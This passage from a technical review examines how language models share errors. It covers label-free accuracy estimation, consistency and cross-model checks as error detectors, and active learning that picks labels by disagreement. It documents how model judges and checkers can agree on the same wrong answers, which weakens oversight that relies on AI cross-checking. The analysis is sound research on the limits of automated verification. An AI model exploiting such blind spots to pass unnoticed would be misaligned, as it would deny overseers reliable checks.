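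coverage = (1 − error rate of the less accurate model) · (1 − ρ/ρ_max)

With independent errors, coverage is simply the less accurate model's success rate on false claims. Correlation then removes a share of it.

A reviewer can't detect shared errors from the number of disputes. On false claims, the two models disagree at a rate of p₁ + p₂ minus twice the rate of false agreement, which is 14% when errors are independent and about 10% when ρ is 0.3. With correlated errors, the reviewer would have fewer disputes to settle and might conclude that the models are better.

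A less similar partner model may not help either, if it is also less accurate. Suppose the model that accepts 10% of false claims is replaced with one that accepts 30%, and this lowers ρ from 0.3 to 0.1. The rate of false agreement is still 2.5%, because the lower correlation offsets the lower accuracy.

Measuring any of these quantities requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues prove a yes-or-no version of the identification result for pairs of opposite claims. They show that swapping which claim in a pair is true can turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any verdict.

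### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

There are nevertheless established methods that estimate accuracy without any correct answers. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from the rate at which two yes-or-no classifiers agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates over all items and e₁₂ is the rate at which they are wrong together. Anyone can observe the left side without labels, but the right side has three unknowns.

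If errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2 · agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three classifiers give three such equations for their three error rates. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e_A)² = 0.64, so A's error rate is 10%. The same steps give 20% for B and 30% for C. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well, because swapping right and wrong answers on every item leaves agreement unchanged. The method must therefore also assume that each classifier does better than chance.

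Now suppose three classifiers all fail on the same 10% of items and err independently on 10% of the rest. Each is wrong on 19% of items, and each pair agrees on 83.8%. The equations give an error rate of 8.9%, less than half the true figure. This is close to the 9% error rate each classifier would have if it had answered the shared 10% correctly.

Because real errors are rarely independent, Platanios and colleagues proposed a version that relaxes the independence assumption. With N classifiers there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might be wrong together. There are only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, each of which gives one equation. Four classifiers therefore give 15 unknowns and 11 equations, which have infinitely many solutions. The method picks the solution in which the errors are closest to independent.

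The relaxed method worked well on a system that learns from web pages whether noun phrases name cities, rivers, fruit or other categories. Four classifiers used different clues, such as spelling or nearby verbs, and its estimates of their error rates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points across 15 categories. The exact formula for independent errors, applied to three of the classifiers, was off by 2.82 points and sometimes produced impossible error rates. In matching brain scans to story passages, the relaxed method's estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

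So agreement can give good estimates even when errors are somewhat dependent, provided that the most independent solution is near the truth, but the agreement rates do not show whether it is. In the example with the shared 10%, the relaxed method would also return 8.9%, because three independent classifiers with that error rate would produce the same agreement rates.

The older approach comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true entry. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the procedure for classifiers. The first step uses the current guesses at the true labels to estimate how often each classifier confuses one label with another. The second step uses those rates to revise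 the probability of each label for every item. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Independence enters when the procedure combines the votes. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) writes the assumption as

P(all the votes | true label) = P(vote 1 | true label) × P(vote 2 | true label) × …

and calls it "often overly simplistic". Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and the two labels are equally common. Each vote multiplies the odds by four, so a unanimous vote gives odds of 1,024 to 1. If the five are copies of one model, the correct odds are 4 to 1. A unanimous mistake thus becomes a near-certain truth in the next round, and it raises the estimated accuracy of every judge that made it.

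Gorbett and colleagues observed this kind of failure. False agreement between two models cannot exceed the better model's error rate, so the researchers used the smaller of the two Dawid–Skene error estimates as a ceiling. For the models' own yes-or-no outputs on claims about film reviews, measured false agreement exceeded this ceiling in 51 of 78 model pairs, compared with only 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements. Reweighting votes doesn't restore the missing information either. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

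Later estimators replace full independence with other assumptions. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows groups of strongly correlated classifiers, which helps when some members of a panel are near-copies and others are not. An error common to every group still looks like a correct answer. For numerical predictions, *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* (2017) assumes that errors are approximately uncorrelated. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints. For example, if no animal is a city, a system that puts one phrase in both categories has made at least one mistake. These constraints bring in knowledge from outside the votes, but they reveal only the shared errors that violate them.

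### Pairs do not determine the whole panel

Even if a developer has correct answers and measures the error correlation of every pair of models, those correlations do not determine how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with three models whose errors could follow either of two patterns, shown here for four equally common questions.

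| Question | Wrong models, pattern 1 | Wrong models, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in pattern 2, and never in pattern 1. A person who reviewed every disputed question would find all the errors in pattern 1 but miss those on question 1 in pattern 2. For yes-or-no questions, the same answers can produce either pattern, because one pattern is the other with right and wrong reversed.

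Larger pools make the difference more serious. Chen considers models that all fail together on a share π of questions and otherwise fail independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is

π + (1 − π)α^m

With π at 5% and α at 20%, each model is wrong on 24% of questions, and the pairwise correlation is only 0.17. Three models all fail on 5.8% of questions and ten on just over 5%, and this rate cannot fall below 5% however many models are added. The Gaussian copula, a common way to extrapolate from pairs, represents the models' answers as correlated bell curves, with a cut-off on each separating right from wrong. When fitted to the same pairs, it predicts that the all-wrong rate falls to zero as the pool grows.

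The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of any system that must output one of its models' answers, because on those questions it has no correct answer to choose. It is also an upper limit on how often unanimous agreement can hide an error from selection by disagreement. Agreement may hide fewer errors on open-ended questions, where the models can give different wrong answers, but when there are only two possible answers, models that are all wrong must all agree.

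## How often are models wrong together?

The rates of shared error that researchers report range from under 2% to nearly 90%, largely because they divide by different totals.

### One model repeating the same mistake

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. For each question, they generated one answer by always picking the most probable next word, then sampled 15 more at random. They used an entailment check, like the one used for semantic entropy, to test whether all 16 meant the same thing. The questions covered trivia and science, and the models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but resampling could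 reveal a smaller share of them.

Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy as an error detector on four models. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, because they barely vary between samples while some correct answers do.

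A probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, can detect errors without repeated samples. When the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The model's internal state thus carries some sign of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one than for varying errors.

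In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most from professional exams. They altered each question instead of repeating it, using up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or shuffling its options, and wrote three variants of each kind. Each observation compares a model's answer to the original question with its answers to the three variants of one kind. The consistency score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the answers match.

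| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency helps to locate errors here, since a reviewer who read only the bottom row would find 40% of the errors in 10% of the observations. But the other 60% of errors would be classed as reliable, and the error rate among the observations that passed the filter would be 5.8%, compared with 8.7% overall. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to a perfect score would hardly help, because missed errors would fall only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations. Zhang and colleagues observed selection by disagreement missing errors, but they applied the filter afterwards to questions with known answers, not in a working system.

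Agreement can be far less reliable on harder questions. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement with itself in 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so high-agreement answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. A smaller model in the family did better when prompted to reason step by step, with 42% of its answers wrong overall and 28% wrong when its agreement was high.

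The participants did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found that the larger model's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's, but no more accurate.

### Several models making the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of shared errors, covering 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. It measures how often a pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where questions have four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong ones. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On a scale where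 chance is 0 and complete agreement is 1, these rates become 0.40 and 0.34, so the two leaderboards are more alike than the raw percentages suggest.

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, uses all the questions. It starts from the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

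observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the next step calculates how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · average of 1/(number of options − 1)

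CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each gets 80% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually give the same answer to 75% of the questions, CAPA is 0.28. CAPA is 0 when models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often.

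Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for developer, architecture and size. Both studies' baselines for chance agreement assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, and CAPA's also assumes that every question is equally hard. Part of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity in how the models work. These measurements did not involve selecting data by disagreement, but they establish the condition under which such selection would fail, which is that models make the same errors.

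Larger panels also fail together. Kohli tested nine models, worth about 2.18 independent judges, on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli calculates that independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Because the task has three labels, judges who are all wrong can still disagree. The panel split between the two wrong labels on 22 of the 51 items, and a rule that sent split votes to a reviewer would have caught them. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total and right on 290 of them (90.9%), whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of this quality would have been 99.99% accurate.

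Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct label, and drew a third of the items from those that divided the annotators most. Some of the panel's "errors" are therefore defensible minority opinions. But ambiguity does not force judges to err together this much, because human annotators had an effective number of 5.79 on these items by the same formula.

Chen found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A Gaussian copula fitted to the error correlation of every pair of models had predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. In a separate group, 18 models all failed on the same five of 63 hard programming problems.

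On multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one of the 52 models that Chen compared answered each of the 130 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. This is weak evidence of what the models know, because 52 random guessers would all miss a four-option question only about three times in ten million. When Chen removed the options and asked for free responses, every model missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Five language models graded those responses, so an error common to the graders could have affected the count. Disagreement would still flag any of those 10 questions on which the models gave different wrong answers.

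In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that models that failed on a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 models failed on only 5 of 305 questions (1.6%). The 87% may overstate the models' similarity. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

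Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on claims that are either true or false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time when they gave their verdicts in text. This fell to 9% when probes on the same models' internal activations gave the verdicts instead. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

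### What a second model catches

Despite these results, Tan and colleagues found that comparing models can reveal many errors that resampling one of them misses. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent.

The criterion is strict because the second model must give the same wrong answer in every sample. The other 90.4% can include questions on which Llama sometimes gave that answer, and a reviewer comparing one answer from each model would miss some of those. Llama was also the larger model and may have known more of the answers. Even so, a second model would expose most of these errors, while resampling Qwen would expose none.

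The errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlapped much more. In the 4,264 observations available for both, Zhang and colleagues counted 159 in which both models were consistently wrong. They calculate that there would have been about 45 if the models' errors were independent. If the models' overall rates of consistent error (5.4% and 5.2%) also held in these observations, a rough estimate is that each made 220 to 230 such errors and about 70% of them coincided. The observations come from at most 800 questions, each altered in several ways, so one hard question can count up to ten times. The count can also include cases in which the two models gave different wrong answers. The difference from 9.6% is still large, and it may reflect the newer models, the subject or the fixed options.

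Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested directly whether a second model can catch confident errors. They gave one model's answer to another model and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words),

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token)), summed over the answer's tokens

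where p is the probability that the second model gives each token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity is 5. A high value is a form of disagreement, and the second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50, so OLMo-7B's own uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance. Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers also worked well, but took more compute. Over pairs that differed in accuracy by more than five points, this method reached 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on school arithmetic problems, while semantic entropy from the first model alone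 reached 0.61 and 0.73. On trivia questions without a supporting text, semantic entropy did slightly better, with 0.80 compared with 0.79.

The method failed for some pairs. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting text, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to similar gaps in the models' knowledge. A more capable checker did better on this kind of question but no better on MMLU. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the checker was never less accurate than the model it checked, so the results do not show how well a weaker model would check a stronger one.

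Till and colleagues pooled the answers of several models before computing semantic entropy. In 92% of 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the pooled score detected errors better than the best single member's score. Its AUROC averaged only 1.8% higher than that member's. The gain over the middle-ranked member was 5.6%, which matters because a user may not know in advance which member is best.

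A detector can have a high AUROC even when models share many errors, because AUROC averages over all errors and the detector can score well by catching the ones that models do not share. For example, in Gorbett and Jana's data, cross-model perplexity rose sharply when only the first model was wrong but stayed far lower when both were wrong.

### What each percentage measures

The reported rates are easier to compare once their denominators are written out.

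| Study | Out of | Share that | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One model's errors | Stay consistent when the question changes | 60% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers | Are wrong | 48% |
| Kim and colleagues | Questions that two models both get wrong | Get the same wrong option from both | 60% (Helm) |
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors | A second model repeats consistently | 9.6% |
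| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims | Two models both accept | 9–13% |
| Kohli | All items | Nine models all get wrong | 5.1% |
| Chen | All mathematics problems | 67 models all get wrong | 5.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues | All multiple-choice questions | 15 models all get wrong | 1.6% |

One set of answers can produce almost this whole range. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. They are both wrong on 80 questions, and on 48 of those they choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 48/80, or 60%. But those 48 identical errors make up 24% of each model's errors and occur on 4.8% of all questions. The models agree on 728 questions (680 right and 48 wrong), so 6.6% of their agreed answers are wrong.

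The appropriate figure depends on the use. Reviewing only the disputed questions will miss 24% of each model's errors. If a new model is trained on the agreed answers, 6.6% of its labels will be wrong. The 60% figure applies to neither use, and it does not mean that comparison misses most errors.

The error rate among high-consistency answers also depends on how often the models are wrong overall. In Zhang and colleagues' study, high-consistency answers were wrong 5.8% of the time, a third less than the models' overall error rate of 8.7%. In Ding's study, they were wrong 48% of the time, less than a tenth below GPT-4.1's overall error rate of about half.

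Fixed answer options make wrong models more likely to match, but they also make it less likely that every model is wrong. Two wrong models match by chance 100% of the time with two options, 33% with four and almost never on open questions, so even Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is far above chance for open questions. Fixed options also let a model be right by luck, which is why the models in a large pool almost never all fail on the same multiple-choice question. A low all-wrong rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the same models would fail separately when they write free text.

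### Why errors coincide

Few of the proposed causes have had a controlled test. The clearest one concerns reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Models with and without reasoning usually differ in many other ways, but Qwen3 can run in either mode with the same weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the two modes at two model sizes on five sets of questions, drawing eight answers to each question. The outcome was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n of the answers are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

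collision index = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers a

With six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", the index is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.14 to 0.26 on competition problems with open numerical answers. The two modes fail on different questions, which could distort the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it on questions where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

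Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But the remaining errors are harder to find by resampling. Althoubi compared samples from one model at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning also makes different models' errors coincide.

#### Developer and model family

Models from the same company make the same mistakes only slightly more often than models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, against an average of 42%. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. In Chen's data, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38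 on a harder one. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answers, and the groups reflected accuracy more than company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Different company names do not guarantee different models either. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

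Gorbett and colleagues measured what a user would gain by choosing a checker from another model family. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on accuracy alone.

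Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse than they should. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without them. The correlation was still lower across families than within them, but false agreement was lower by at most one percentage point, and neither difference was statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. These results are for probes, so the benefit could be somewhat different for text verdicts. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so someone choosing a checker would learn much more from testing the pair on labelled claims than from knowing who made the models.

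#### Tempting options and hard questions

Some agreement comes from the format of a test. Ding shuffled the answer options on GPQA and found that part of the apparent confidence depended on their position. According to Althoubi's account of that test, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Position cannot explain all of the agreement, because Zhang and colleagues found errors that remained after shuffling, and Althoubi's comparison held any preference for a position fixed.

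A wrong option can also attract models by its content. In Kohli's panel, wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Manrique and colleagues noticed that models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option when the correct one was "none of the above" or "both". Both findings only describe which options models chose, so researchers would have to rewrite the wrong options and see whether the agreement disappears to test whether content explains it. In Chen's experiment, removing the options increased joint failure, so tempting options are not necessary for it.

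Models may err together because some questions are hard for all of them. To test this, Kohli estimated how often each judge on a panel of models errs on items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated independent votes at those error rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%. Shared difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. But human disagreement measures which questions people find ambiguous, and these may differ from the questions that are hard for models.

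#### Errors in the answer key

When a test's answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the true answer are recorded as making the same error. These false errors make up a larger share of recorded errors as models become more accurate. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and the models give the true answer to those questions, false errors account for 5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of those of a model that scores 95%. This could explain some of the reported rise in shared errors as models become more capable.

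Manrique and colleagues inspected the questions that nearly every model failed. Of the five that all 15 missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one required a document that the models were not given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, contained an option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Universal failure on this test therefore reflects problems with the questions as much as weaknesses in the models.

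Labelling mistakes do not explain all shared errors, however. Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between probes on a set of simple, curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

#### Shared training data

The most obvious explanation for shared errors is that models learn the same falsehoods from the same text. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in training data and biases from later supervised training as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but they leave both to future experiments. Comparing models from different developers does not settle whether shared text is the cause, because the developers may still train on much of the same public text. To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text with and without a particular false statement, then count how often the models repeat it together.

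## Does choosing labels by disagreement beat choosing at random?

A developer with a budget for 4,000 labels can spend it on items that models disagree about or on items chosen at random. Random choice is hard to beat because it takes almost no computation and gives a representative sample of the data. Choosing by disagreement can also fail to beat it for reasons unrelated to the errors models share, for example if the disputed items are too noisy to learn from. A null result therefore doesn't show that the training set lacked labels on items where the models agreed on a wrong answer.

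In active learning with an ensemble, the models score a batch of unlabelled items, a person labels the items whose scores differ most between models, and the ensemble retrains. To test whether choosing by disagreement helps, researchers repeat this loop with randomly chosen items and keep everything else the same.

### Clips of robots and games

In their 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues normally used an ensemble of three reward models and sent people the tenth of the candidate clip pairs on which the models disagreed most.

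Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program computed these labels from the task's true score, so they contained no human mistakes. The results varied by task, and choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and said the ideal would be to choose queries by the expected value of the answer.

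Some of the same researchers soon abandoned the rule and chose their clips at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that choosing by disagreement did no better than random sampling and slowed the updates of the reward model.

### Summaries that people had compared

Gleave and Irving tested the loop on language models with real human preferences. Their pool held 92,858 comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, and people had already picked the better summary in each. The algorithm started without these labels. For each query, it drew 16 comparisons at random and received the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

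The reward models had 417 million parameters. Every ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a randomly initialised final layer. Each member trained on its own random half of the labels.

Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three other rules, which chose the comparison with the highest variance across members, the comparison with the least confident prediction, or a comparison based on the scores of a single member picked at random. Over five runs, none of the three produced significantly more accurate models than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles. Selecting by disagreement therefore showed no clear benefit, although the task left little room for improvement. A model of this size trained on the whole pool matched the human choice only about 62% of the time, compared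 with 50% for guessing.

Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement tracks error to find out why the rule had failed. Human choices are too noisy for this, so they used a model trained on the full pool as an oracle and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranks the comparisons exactly by error. Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough.

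Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. Networks trained from scratch start with different random weights, but these all started from the same pretrained model, with the same knowledge and gaps, and fine-tuning changed them only a little. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also keeps the members similar. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several models separately, but they did not compare such an ensemble with their own, so the explanation remains untested.

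### Newer experiments with language models

The clearest positive result comes from *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026). *AERO* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without needing a reward model to score its outputs. It adds an ensemble of reward models to decide who labels each prompt and which responses to compare. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. Prompts with high vote entropy, meaning the reward models disagree, go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest.

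As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same proportion of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget, and it was better over the whole range of budgets in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, disagreement would win all three pairs by chance one time in eight.

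A fixed reward model, which always gives the same answer to the same comparison, provided the labels in this experiment. The same model also computed the win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a separate judge, AERO matched or slightly beat the closest competing method with 30% to 40% fewer queries. That method also chooses its comparisons actively, so this result does not compare disagreement with random choice.

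AERO suggests that an ensemble of reward models can produce useful disagreement despite Gleave and Irving's result. One possible reason is a training penalty that keeps each model close to its own random starting weights, so the models stay different from one another. None of the control experiments removed this penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that whether choosing labels by disagreement beats choosing at random depends on what the labels are for. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to choose two of the answers, and asked a language model to judge which was better. They used these comparisons to fine-tune a language model and to train a reward model.

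| How the pair was chosen | Average gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The gains are measured against the untrained starting model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as real if it is at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no different for reward modelling. They argue that large gaps work well because a clearly good answer paired with a clearly bad one gives a less noisy signal than two similar answers.

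*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead that pairs with nearly equal rewards are the most informative to query, and derives a guarantee on the number of labels needed. The Bradley-Terry model partly supports this. If a person prefers one answer with probability p, the information a label carries about the gap between the two rewards (its Fisher information) is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A near-tie can therefore help fit a reward function, even if it gives a language model little contrast to learn from. But this difference between fitting a reward function and training a language model cannot fully explain the results of Melikidze and colleagues, because pairs with large gaps also produced better reward models.

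*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain in win rate over random choice for language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. The selection rule used one model's entropy and its implied reward gap, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles. The rule did help with one weak model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random choice. With one of the judges, Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy fell by about 12 points under random choice and by 0.4 points under the rule.

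In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on either disputed or random prompts. A separate judge scored the models trained on disputed prompts higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average lead was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a loss. With only three pairs, their exact two-sided test could not have given a p-value below 0.25. The preference labels came from the ensemble's own average score, so labelling the disputed prompts added no knowledge from outside the ensemble.

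The clear gains, in AERO and in some of the 2017 tasks, came in experiments that used automatic labellers, whose labels are always consistent. Gleave and Irving's experiment used human preferences and found no gain. Noise in human labels is a plausible reason for the different results, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

### Noisy and unlearnable items

The items on which models disagree may also be the ones people find harder to judge. Suppose labellers make mistakes on 5% of clear comparisons and 35% of close ones. If a fifth of the pool is close, 11% of the labels in a random sample will be wrong. If half of the comparisons chosen by disagreement are close, 20% of their labels will be wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but they used the same rate for clear and close comparisons.

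Ensemble members can disagree on an evenly balanced comparison, although in theory they would all predict 50% and the variance would be zero. Each member learns from a limited set of noisy labels, so one may predict 60% and another 40% only because their samples differed. Selecting by disagreement favors ambiguous items only to a limited extent, however, since Mickus and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between disagreement among models and disagreement among annotators.

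Singhal and colleagues filter out pairs on which the members' predictions have a high average entropy, roughly those where each member predicts close to 50%. Removing the filter lowered win rates only slightly. That result is weak evidence about human labels, because their labeller had no random noise for the filter to remove. The filter also discards many of the near-ties that the method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* would send to a labeller.

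Some items have clear answers that a given model cannot learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four sets of questions about images. One method, BALD, was run by switching off random parts of a single network and treating each variant as a committee member. The methods generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse, although active learning had greatly reduced the number of labels needed for simpler tasks such as classifying topics.

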